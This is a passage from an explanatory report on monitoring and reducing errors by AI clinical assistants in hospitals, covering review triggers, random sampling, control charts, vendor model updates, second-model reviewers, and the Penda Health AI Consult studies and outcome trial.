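- a doctor later makes a diagnosis that was not on the assistant's list
- the doctor rejects the output or rewrites most of it
- the output mentions a drug that is not in the patient's record
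- the patient or a member of staff complains

The second rule would have flagged the abscess case. The third can find near misses, but it will also flag good advice that a doctor wrongly rejected, as clinicians at Penda Health often did.

Because triggers miss patients who recover despite bad advice, the hospital also needs to review a random sample of unflagged visits. Reviewers should receive flagged and unflagged visits together without knowing which is which, because someone who knows that a visit was flagged will expect to find an error.

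To limit hindsight bias, reviewers first see only what was available at the time: any recording, the note, the question and the assistant's answer. They write down whether the answer was wrong and whether the doctor should have noticed. Then they learn what happened to the patient and can revise their verdict, but the hospital keeps both versions. The hospital can then estimate how much knowing the outcome influences its reviewers by counting the verdicts that change from "acceptable" to "error".

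Some programmes review every response. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) mentions that a physician must rate every reply from Mo, Alan Health's chatbot, within 15 minutes. Staff also monitor all the responses of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contact the patient if one is inappropriate. Unlike a review weeks later, this can protect the patient who is using the chatbot. But at ten minutes per visit, reviewing 20,000 visits would take more than 3,300 hours.

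### How many errors did the triggers miss?

Suppose doctors use the assistant in 20,000 visits. Triggers flag 600 of these, and reviewers confirm 120 errors. The reviewers also check a random 300 of the other 19,400 visits and find four more errors.

| Group | Visits | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 600 | 120 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 19,400 | 300 | 4 | about 259 |
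| Total | 20,000 | 900 | 124 | about 379 |

The 259 comes from applying the sample's error rate to all the unflagged visits:

4 ÷ 300 × 19,400 ≈ 259

The triggers found fewer than a third of the estimated 379 errors (120). A hospital that counted only confirmed errors from flagged visits would have reported errors in 0.6% of visits, rather than the estimated 1.9%.

The estimate is very uncertain because each of the four errors stands for about 65 visits. For small counts like this, statisticians often use an "exact" interval. If the true rate were 3.38%, a sample of 300 would contain four or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.36%, the sample would contain four or more only 2.5% of the time. Those two rates are the limits of the 95% confidence interval:

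lower limit: 120 + 0.0036 × 19,400 ≈ 190

upper limit: 120 + 0.0338 × 19,400 ≈ 776

The triggers may therefore have found anywhere from 15% to 63% of the errors. If reviewers checked 1,200 unflagged visits instead of 300 and found errors at the same rate, the estimated range for total errors would narrow to roughly 270 to 540. The extra 900 reviews would take about 150 hours.

The interval accounts for sampling chance but not for reviewers' mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly sees an error in one of every 100 sound answers, 300 visits will produce about three false errors, so most of the four errors could be false. A second reviewer should check every error from the random sample because each one has a large effect on the total.

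### The same flaw in many patients

A doctor's misreading of a dose usually affects one patient, but a flaw in an AI assistant can affect every patient in the same situation, at every hospital that uses the model. A speaker quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* warns that such an error could recur across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognises it.

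Clinicians at Duke University's hospitals found a flaw of this kind in Scout, the hospitals' own tool for searching and summarising patient records. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that they were testing a discharge-summary task in April 2026 when they noticed that the model sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, so only people who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. The developers instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate doses. They added this instruction first to the task under test and later to all of Scout, which protected users who had never encountered the problem.

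The team caught the flaw before any affected summary entered a patient's chart. If a hospital finds a flaw later, it needs to search for other cases of the same error. Duke can do this for prompts that its staff save for reuse, because each has an identifier and the system logs every use along with the response.

In the abscess case, the hospital could search its consultation recordings for patients who mentioned a recent injection or procedure elsewhere, then check whether the scribe's notes include it. Suppose the search finds 240 such visits, and the notes for 60 of them omit the injection or procedure. Staff could correct those notes and call any of the 60 patients who had back pain or a fever. The hospital can then keep the search as a permanent trigger. When a hospital discovers a doctor's oversight, it can seldom find other patients affected by the same oversight this way.

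Logs can also help a hospital find a repeated flaw that nobody at the bedside could have seen. At the University Hospital of Bern, Noori's team used MedLog to monitor BEACON, an AI system that warns intensive care staff when a patient's circulation or breathing may fail. The longer it had been since a patient's last laboratory test, the lower the risk BEACON predicted, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The same records confirmed a staff complaint by showing that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already paying close attention. The hospital stopped sending doctors those alarms.

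A flaw may be too rare in any one tool to attract attention. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose monitoring by "capability", meaning a general skill such as summarising, instead of by task. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses the same model for hospital summaries, scribe notes and discharge instructions, and each tool occasionally leaves something out. The hospital has to combine the three sets of reports to see that omissions occur when the input is too long. It then corrects all three tools with one change. Kellogg and colleagues accept that the riskiest uses would still need separate monitoring.

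### Changes overnight

Doctors' habits usually change gradually, but a vendor can replace the model behind an assistant between one clinic session and the next. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* (2026) tracked leading LLM services over time and found that they varied widely in stability and sometimes got worse without any announcement. Kellogg and colleagues point out that a hospital may not know when a vendor has changed its model.

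The matching safeguard is a fixed set of test cases with agreed answers, which the hospital runs before it accepts an update. Stanford keeps one for each of its ChatEHR "automations", which perform predefined tasks such as identifying patients who may need hospice care. Staff rerun the cases whenever the vendor updates or withdraws the underlying model. They also periodically re-extract some test patients' records, because changes in how the hospital stores data can cause errors even if the model stays the same.

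Duke added two such tests after finding a rare fault in May 2026. Part of Scout's search could fail midway, and the model would then write an answer without any evidence to draw on. Duke now runs the tests before every release to confirm that this cannot happen.

Staff need to compare the old and new versions of an AI assistant case by case, because the total score on a test set can stay the same even when the new version makes more dangerous errors. Suppose both versions answer 190 of 200 cases correctly. The new version may have corrected six old errors and introduced six others. If the new errors all involve doses of blood thinners, the hospital should reject the update.

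*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled experiments used to decide which changes to release in Hyperscribe, a tool from the records company Canvas Medical. The median score rose from 84% to 95% over seven versions. That is encouraging, but developers who repeatedly choose versions by their test scores may end up with a tool that performs better on the test than in the clinic. A hospital can reduce this risk by hiding some test cases from the developers and adding new ones. Stanford adds clinicians' verdicts on real outputs to its test sets.

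The test can stop a bad update, but staff still have to monitor the assistant after an update passes, because even a perfect score on 200 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5%, by the rule of three. If the vendor does not announce its updates, staff should also run the test on a schedule, perhaps weekly.

### Different answers to the same question

Bolla and colleagues found that a model's answer can change between runs, so an assistant that passes a test once may fail it the next time. However, *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* describes a 2026 test in which ChatGPT 5.4 made the same choice whenever it was asked again to choose between the same two sensitive concepts, although rewording the prompt changed some of its choices. The test took place in a single session and offered only fixed choices, so free-text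 advice might well vary more.

Hospitals should run each important test case many times. Suppose an assistant fails to send a patient with a spinal abscess to hospital in one run out of ten. A single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs have a 35% chance (0.9^10). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the hospital needs 29 runs, because 0.9^29 is just under 5%. Running a model 29 times costs little, but checking the answers takes time, so hospitals should reserve this for cases in which a wrong answer could be dangerous. Some runs should use different wording, as doctors and patients will.

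Repetition can also serve as a trigger in daily use. The software could ask the model each question five times and flag the visit if the answers disagree. This check would miss errors that the model makes consistently. In the invented rerun of the abscess case, the assistant left out the abscess in 46 of 50 runs. At that rate, all five answers would leave it out about two-thirds of the time, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that they were correct.

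### Control charts

Error rates vary from week to week even when nothing has changed. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, helps staff decide when a rise is large enough to investigate. They plot each week's error rate against a centre line, which is the usual rate, and an upper limit, normally three standard deviations above it.

Suppose reviewers check 200 random outputs a week and usually find errors in 2% of them, or four. The upper limit is:

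2% + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 200) ≈ 4.97%

A week would need at least ten errors (5%) to cross the limit. If the true error rate has not changed, chance alone will produce that many about once in 134 weeks, so false alarms are rare. But if the rate doubles to 4%, the chart has only a 28% chance of showing it in any given week. On average, patients would receive twice as many wrong answers for three or four weeks before the chart showed the change.

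A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the evidence over time. Each week, staff subtract an allowance from the number of errors and add the result to a running total that never falls below zero. With an allowance of six, weeks with seven, nine, eight and nine errors bring the total to 1, 4, 6 and 9. An alarm set to go off above six would do so in the fourth week, although no week reached ten errors. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation of a monitoring service that several hospitals could share, lists earlier studies that applied CUSUM charts to clinical AI.

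An alarm shows that something has changed but not what. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for declines in performance. In New York, for example, Noori's team found that a model for predicting whether patients would keep their appointments did worse during severe weather. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) notes that users also adapt their prompts and expectations as they gain experience. The cause of an alarm is easier to find if the hospital marks the dates of updates, new user groups and changes of reviewer on the monitoring chart.

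Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. Reviewing 200 outputs a week would take about 33 hours. IHI, an American healthcare quality organisation, suggests that a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist share responsibility for each model, but acknowledges that most health systems lack the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively.

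### What hospitals have published so far

Stanford has published the most detailed results. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes its framework for checking whether a system is running properly, whether its outputs are accurate and whether it does any good. It links each kind of failure to an action, so staff know when to modify a tool or switch it off.

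Shah and colleagues checked a random 10% of ChatEHR conversations from September to December 2025. They broke each summary into separate facts and compared these with the patient's record.

| | July 2025 pilot | September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

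An inaccuracy here is a statement that contradicts the record. In the pilot, most errors involved numbers, the order of events, who did what, or the overall plan of care.

Half of the later summaries contained two or more unsupported claims, yet 73% of the ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. Many of the errors may have been trivial, or users may not have noticed them. The published error rates cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not include severity.

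The method also cannot detect omissions, because it checks only what the summary contains. Physicians who used a different Stanford tool to draft discharge summaries reported omissions in 25% of 100 summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to Stanford University (2026). ChatEHR's fact check could have passed every sentence in one of those drafts, which correctly described a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the treatment had finished and that the tablets were to prevent a different problem. A physician thought the omissions could cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers saw no risk.

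Duke makes its checks stricter as more people use a saved prompt. Before sharing one with up to about five colleagues, its author must test it on at least five patient cases, and it must achieve a success rate above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance. For six to 20 users, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs. Wider use requires central approval and continuous automated checks. By August 2026, staff had used 752 saved prompts, and only two had completed central approval.

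It makes sense to check a prompt more thoroughly when it can affect more patients, but the first step is a weak test. With five cases, a prompt must work on all five to score above 85%, and one that works only 55% of the time would do that about once in 20 attempts. Yeh and colleagues say nobody has independently validated the thresholds. They also did not keep a complete series of incidents, so their results do not include an error rate for Scout in routine use.

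The AIM-HEALTH study in Brescia, Italy, began collecting data in May 2026 and has no results yet. An LLM writes a plain-language discharge document for each of 200 heart and kidney patients, using the hospital's discharge report and a recording of the discharge conversation. The treating doctor checks every document and withholds any that are unsuitable. When each unit has completed about 30%, 60% and 100% of its documents, the researchers review the errors found so far, and experts who did not take part in the first check examine a sample.

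Pelizzari and colleagues also ask doctors whether each error came from the source documents, which helps separate the model's mistakes from the hospital's. Because there is a recording, the system can also look for things that someone said but nobody wrote down. The weak point is the plan for handling repeated errors. The researchers will reassess the system if they see "recurrent or severe" errors, but they have set no number in advance because no benchmark exists for such a tool. A provisional limit would still be useful, because without one, a team that wants its study to continue has to decide how many errors are too many after seeing them.

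Imperial College London's *Embedding AI Error Detection Into Primary Care Safety Culture*, published in late 2025, proposes that general practices treat AI mistakes as safety errors instead of technical glitches. Practices would review and sample outputs, escalate problems and ask patients to look for discrepancies. The proposal focuses mainly on "silent errors", which enter the record unnoticed and mislead the next reader.

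Having patients check their notes as well is sensible, since the abscess patient could have seen that her injection was missing. But a small practice cannot learn much from sampling alone. If it reviews five notes a week and 2% contain a serious error, it will find about five such notes a year, far too few for a control chart. Practices that use the same tool would have to combine their results to have enough data for one.

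### A second model as reviewer

Because human review is slow, hospitals are starting to use a second model to check the first. To take invented figures, suppose the second model catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs. If the 20,000 visits contain 379 errors, it would catch about 303 of them and raise 981 false alarms. Clinicians would review 1,284 flagged visits, about twice as many as with the triggers, but would find two and a half times as many errors.

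That calculation assumes that the second model is equally likely to catch any error. But many LLMs are trained on similar text in similar ways, so Kellogg and colleagues advise checking related models when one shows a weakness. If 100 of the 379 errors came from something both models get wrong, such as an outdated dose, the second model would catch none of those and about 223 of the other 279. It would miss 156 errors instead of 76, and the hospital would have no sign that it had missed more.

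Different products may also fail in similar ways. IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026) reports that Ontario's Auditor General examined 20 AI scribes approved for the province's doctors and found that 17 missed important mental health details. This second-hand summary does not show whether they missed the same details or whether the products share an underlying model. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a second vendor's model will catch what the first one misses.

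Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a system that uses a group of other models to estimate how uncertain a brain-bleed detector's result is, so a radiologist knows when to look more carefully without waiting for a confirmed diagnosis. But if all the models miss the same bleed, their agreement falsely reassures the radiologist.

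Hospitals need people to check the model that reviews the assistant's answers. At Duke, a second model screens outputs, but a person must confirm a problem before anyone reports it as fact. Kellogg and colleagues call for regular human checks to "audit the auditor". The study that tracked LLM services over time recalibrated its reviewing model every week and compared its scores with ratings from people who did not know which service had written each answer. Both steps also guard against misleading changes in the measured error rate, which may jump when the vendor updates the reviewing model even though the assistant has not changed.

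The errors that the second model misses are harder to measure. The hospital could test the model on the 120 errors that the triggers found, but those are the errors that left visible signs. The four errors from the random sample are more representative, but they are far too few. Staff can plant plenty of errors in copies of real notes, but only the kinds they think of. So people still have to read a random sample of the outputs that the second model passed.

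The information available to a reviewing model may matter more than which model it is. In the abscess case, a weak model with the recording could find that the note omitted the injection, but a stronger model with only the note could not.

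## What reduces errors and the harm they cause?

When monitoring turns up a recurring error, the hospital has to choose a remedy. Researchers have proposed many remedies for diagnostic error but tested only some of them on real patients, and few studies have checked whether the patients' health improved.

The systematic review *Patient safety strategies targeted at diagnostic errors* (2013) covered 109 studies. Fourteen were randomised trials, and 11 of those reported fewer errors. *Interventions targeted at reducing diagnostic error* (Dave, Bui and colleagues, 2021) searched for studies from 2012 to 2019 and found 20, of which 18 reported improvements. Studies of remedies that fail are less likely to be published, so these success rates are probably too high. The later review also counted a more accurate diagnosis as an improvement, even if nobody measured the patient's health. Technology,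 specific techniques and changes in procedure had the best results in that review, partly because researchers had studied them most.

The table sets the main remedies beside their nearest equivalents for AI.

| Remedy for clinicians | What it has changed | Equivalent for AI | What tests have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against biases | Mostly trainees' test results | Prompt to be more careful | Answers to written cases |
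| Checklists | Errors in particular procedures | Compulsory screening for dangerous diseases | Scores on cases and notes |
| Feedback on errors | Perhaps radiologists' error rates | Alerts that teach the clinician | Alerts and rated errors |
| Second reading | Missed diagnoses | Second model as critic | Scores on written consultations |
| Triggers for overdue tests | Time to evaluation | AI alert during the visit | Rated errors and patient outcomes |

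### Telling doctors and models to be careful

Training against cognitive biases teaches doctors to recognise habits such as anchoring and to pause before settling on a diagnosis. *Cognitive interventions to reduce diagnostic error* (Graber, 2012) found that most tests of such methods involved trainees in artificial settings, so the results may not apply to practice. Telling doctors to slow down may not help either, since in experiments those told to be thorough did no better than those told to hurry.

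The equivalent for a model is an instruction in its prompt. In Handler's test of premature closure, telling models to be cautious made them decline more of the questions that had no correct option. Declining was always the right response to those questions, but in a clinic, a cautious assistant may leave out something the patient needs.

NOHARM counts such omissions as harm, and in that study the effect of a cautious prompt depended on the model. Wu and colleagues tried two prompts. The first told the model to avoid harm at all costs and to limit itself to five recommendations unless more were necessary. The second told it to maximise benefit and minimise harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recommended actions freely, was safer with the first prompt, while GPT-5, which already recommended few, was safer with the second. A hospital therefore has to test a cautious prompt on its own assistant and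 retest it when the vendor changes the model.

### Checklists and guidelines

Checklists work best when every item has a definite answer. *Interventions to reduce the incidence of medical error and its financial burden* describes checks on the patient's identity, consent, and the correct side and site, followed by a final check by the radiologist. Errors fell from 0.03% (9 of 32,982) to 0.005%. A list can remind a physician to consider pneumonia, but the physician still has the harder job of deciding whether the patient has it. According to *Diagnostic error in the emergency department*, diagnostic checklists can be effective in localised settings, but researchers have tested few of the suggested remedies in clinical trials.

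Ma, Giuffrè and colleagues (2026), in *A safety-oriented hypothetico-deductive framework for AI-assisted differential diagnosis*, built a kind of checklist into an AI system called AegisDx. The system has to list a broad range of possible diagnoses, screen for dangerous diseases that a doctor must not miss, and check its reasoning against medical evidence. On published emergency cases, its top three diagnoses included at least one of these dangerous diseases 78% of the time, compared with 52% without the checklist. Physicians also compared its output with GPT-5's on 43 real emergency notes, without knowing which system had produced which, and gave AegisDx an average safety score of 4.55 out of 5 and GPT-5 4.31.

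A screen like this might have put a spinal infection on the list in the abscess case, even without the injection in the note. But a system that has to look for dangerous diseases will probably also suggest them more often for patients who don't have them. Scoring the list would not capture the resulting scans and hospital admissions.

Another remedy is to give the model the relevant guidelines. LiSA 1.0, a clinical tool that searches medical sources, was among the systems with the fewest severe errors in the first version of NOHARM, but general models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well. Advice that follows guidelines can still be unsafe. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, where an early version of its AI checker was in use in 2024.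 The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of visits, yet the physicians found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians carried 67 of these into their final notes. But in 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's first draft was completely gone from the final notes.

### Feedback and second readers

Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues (2019), in *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, looked only for remedies that clinicians had used with real patients. Of the 2,431 articles they screened, 26 qualified. They found some evidence that radiology departments make fewer errors over time if they record their errors and discuss them in team meetings.

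Such a meeting normally has no effect on an LLM in clinical use unless somebody changes the model or its instructions. Duke's developers changed Scout's instructions, telling it never to calculate doses. The Taiwanese hospitals went further and stopped using their model for vital signs. Stopping a model's use for a task rules out its errors in that task, but the hospital still has to check whatever replaces it. Both changes were repairs to systems already in use, not controlled tests, so they can't show how much harm such limits prevent.

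The evidence for second reading is better. In trauma care, *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* found that an additional review of each patient reduced missed diagnoses. In the Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than two radiologists without it.

For LLMs, the second reader can be another model. Wu and colleagues had one model answer each NOHARM consultation, then had one or two others revise the answer to make it less harmful. The five best teams of three models scored 8.0 percentage points higher on safety than the five best single models (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 12.1), and 4.9 points higher than the five best pairs. Teams also did better when their models came from different companies, which fits the concern that similar models miss the same errors.

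The best team started with Llama 4 Scout, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and then LiSA 1.0. On its own, Llama 4 Scout recommended the highest proportion of actions of doubtful value, so the later models may have done well partly by shortening a long list.

The 8-point gain is probably somewhat overstated. The researchers tried well over 100 combinations but only 31 single models, so the combinations had more chances of a lucky score. The tested models are also now old, and nobody used the revised advice to treat a patient.

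### Following up test results

A test helps a patient only if somebody acts on the result. In closed-loop follow-up, staff check that each abnormal result has led to the next step, and a trigger can find patients who have not had that step.

*Electronic trigger-based intervention to reduce delays in diagnostic evaluation for cancer* (Murphy, Wu and Thomas, 2015) reports a randomised trial of electronic triggers designed to detect results that suggested lung, colorectal or prostate cancer but had no recorded follow-up. The triggers flagged 1,256 of 10,673 patients with abnormal findings, according to Medical Xpress' *EHR triggers cut time to diagnostic cancer evaluation* (2015).

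AJMC's *Study shows promise for EHR-based algorithm in reducing cancer diagnostic delays* describes a trial with 72 primary care clinicians at two sites. In the intervention group, researchers read each record the algorithm flagged, emailed the clinician and telephoned if necessary. The median time to evaluation for possible colorectal cancer was 104 days in this group and 200 days in the control group. Evaluation was also faster for prostate cancer, but the difference for lung cancer was not significant. The trial did not measure whether patients lived longer.

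A later trial, *A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results* (Zubkoff, Zimolzak and colleagues, 2024), used similar triggers and found no benefit. It gave US veterans' hospitals the triggers, six months of coaching and a list of possible improvements. Eleven hospitals completed the programme. The share of abnormal results with timely follow-up changed by −0.8 percentage points for colorectal cancer (95% confidence interval −6.9 to 5.3) and 0.4 points for lung cancer (−5.2 to 5.9).

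The pandemic disrupted the programme, which may have weakened it. But the two trials also used the triggers differently. In the first, someone contacted the clinician about a particular patient. In the second, each hospital chose its own response, and ten of the 11 gave patients better access to their results. None gave clinicians more time to review results, although that was an option. The lesson for AI is that an alert needs someone with the time and responsibility to act on it, as Penda Health also found.

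### Penda Health's study of errors

Penda runs affordable clinics in and around Nairobi. Its checker, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review the electronic record while the clinician fills it in. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks optional advice. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up alert before continuing, but can still leave the plan unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. In total, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579.

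The researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main analysis left out the first month, when clinicians were getting used to the tool. The error rates in the table are reconstructed from the published reductions.

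| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Penda had to work hard to get clinicians to heed the alerts. In early tests, the model checked the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check to the moment the clinician finished a section of the record. It also stopped the tool from raising red alerts over minor gaps in the history and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

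Even so, 35% to 40% of visits in the group with the tool at first ended with an unresolved red alert. The rate was about the same in the other group, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. In the first month, before this campaign, the reduction in diagnostic errors was only 6% and could have been due to chance.

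Only clinicians with the tool received the campaign's coaching, which included advice to write up visits as they happened. The 16% is therefore the combined effect of the software and the campaign. Some of these clinicians might have improved with the coaching alone.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool but did not fall in the other group. Those with the tool may have learned to give better care, or to write notes that don't trigger a red alert.

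The colours were a rough guide to quality, but a green tick was not an all-clear. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with yellow and 21% of those that ended with green. The colours show the severity of the problem the model detected, not its confidence in that finding. A display of uncertainty, such as Stanford's for its brain-bleed detector, would need separate testing to see whether clinicians respond to it sensibly.

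### How far to trust the ratings

Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed poorly on whether it contained an error. Their kappa was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment, about half that of the two Swiss chart reviewers. Because the raters did not know who had the tool, random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

More seriously, the tool changed the records the physicians were rating. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. A clinician who had always asked about breathlessness but seldom wrote down the answer would appear to improve once the tool prompted a fuller note. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) makes the related criticism that reviewing a record tests its internal consistency but cannot account for what the clinician missed or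 left out.

The reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians rated the records and 22% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it was meant to measure once people aim for it. Here, one OpenAI model had advised the clinicians and another rated their records.

OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these ties could have influenced the result, but independent confirmation was still important.

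Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

Staff filed 12 safety reports, and the researchers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician could not see the red alerts the software was recording. The other was an infant with low oxygen, for whom the tool had recommended giving oxygen. Alerts were unreliable early in the rollout, and it is unclear whether the infant's clinician saw them.

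Safety reports include only the harm that somebody noticed. Penda's staff had also audited 100 cases from the earlier version of the tool and rated no output unsafe, but the physicians who reviewed the 1,469 records found harmful advice in 7.8%. At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful advice in 100 cases would be about 3 in 10,000, so the two teams probably had different standards for what counted as harmful.

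### The trial of patient outcomes

Four days after the first study ended, Agweyu and colleagues began a trial at 16 Penda clinics to find out whether patients did better with AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Researchers telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14 and lost touch with about 1%.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

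| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct use of antibiotics in fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

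None of these differences was statistically significant. The odds ratio for treatment failure was below 1, which favours the tool, even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. The two results can differ because the odds ratio adjusts for differences between clinics and clinicians, and the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. If clinics like that had more treatment failures anyway, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase.

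There were 33 serious adverse events during the trial: 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. Independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. By the rule of three, finding no serious harm from the tool in 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,600, assuming that the reviewers would have recognised such harm. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary but acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

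OpenAI had less influence this time. It gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### Why fewer errors may not mean healthier patients

The trial also produced evidence that the records had improved. The expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI Consult for both diagnosis and treatment plan. However, patients' outcomes in the same trial did not clearly improve.

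One reason is that most errors in primary care do no lasting damage. Many patients have conditions that get better without treatment, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In the 2025 study, physicians found a treatment error in more than half of visits without the tool, yet only 4.3% of the patients who answered the call were not feeling better.

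Suppose AI Consult prevents treatment errors in 72 of every 1,000 visits, as the 2025 study suggests, and one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure:

72 × 0.02 ≈ 1.4 failures prevented per 1,000 visits

That would be about seven fewer failures among the 4,693 patients in the AI group. A count of about 94 typically varies by ten in either direction through chance, so the trial could not have detected a benefit this small.

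Agweyu's team designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That was optimistic for a tool that had reduced rated errors by 13% to 16%. Detecting a 13% fall in failures would require about 128,000 patients and 1,400 clinicians, according to a standard calculation using the trial's own assumptions. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, gives a similar figure of 139,000 patients.

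Some benefits would also appear too late for the trial to measure. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whose clinician thought he had a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, he might well have seemed fine on day 14. Untreated high blood pressure can likewise take years to cause a stroke.

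Patients' reports can make bad care look better than good care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. The patients given inappropriate medicines may have been satisfied because they got the drugs they expected.

Another explanation may be that the tool improved the notes more than the care. The results for antibiotics and high blood pressure somewhat support this, because they depend less on how well the clinician wrote up the visit, and neither improved. But the antibiotic comparison included only 315 patients.

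Finally, the tool may have had a weaker effect on care in the trial than in the first study. The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, and clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that the panel reviewed. Some clinicians in the control group may also have learned from AI Consult before the trial began, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

The trial's best estimate was that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but the true benefit could be zero. The model cost about four cents per patient, so if that estimate is right, preventing each failure would cost about $8, not counting the cost of installing and maintaining the system.

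A hospital that reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors therefore cannot assume that it has prevented 16% of the harm. If most of the prevented errors were incomplete histories, it may have prevented almost no harm. Another programme could save lives while barely changing the total number of errors, for example by making sure that every infant with low oxygen receives treatment. Ranking the two by error counts alone would put the hospital's programme first.

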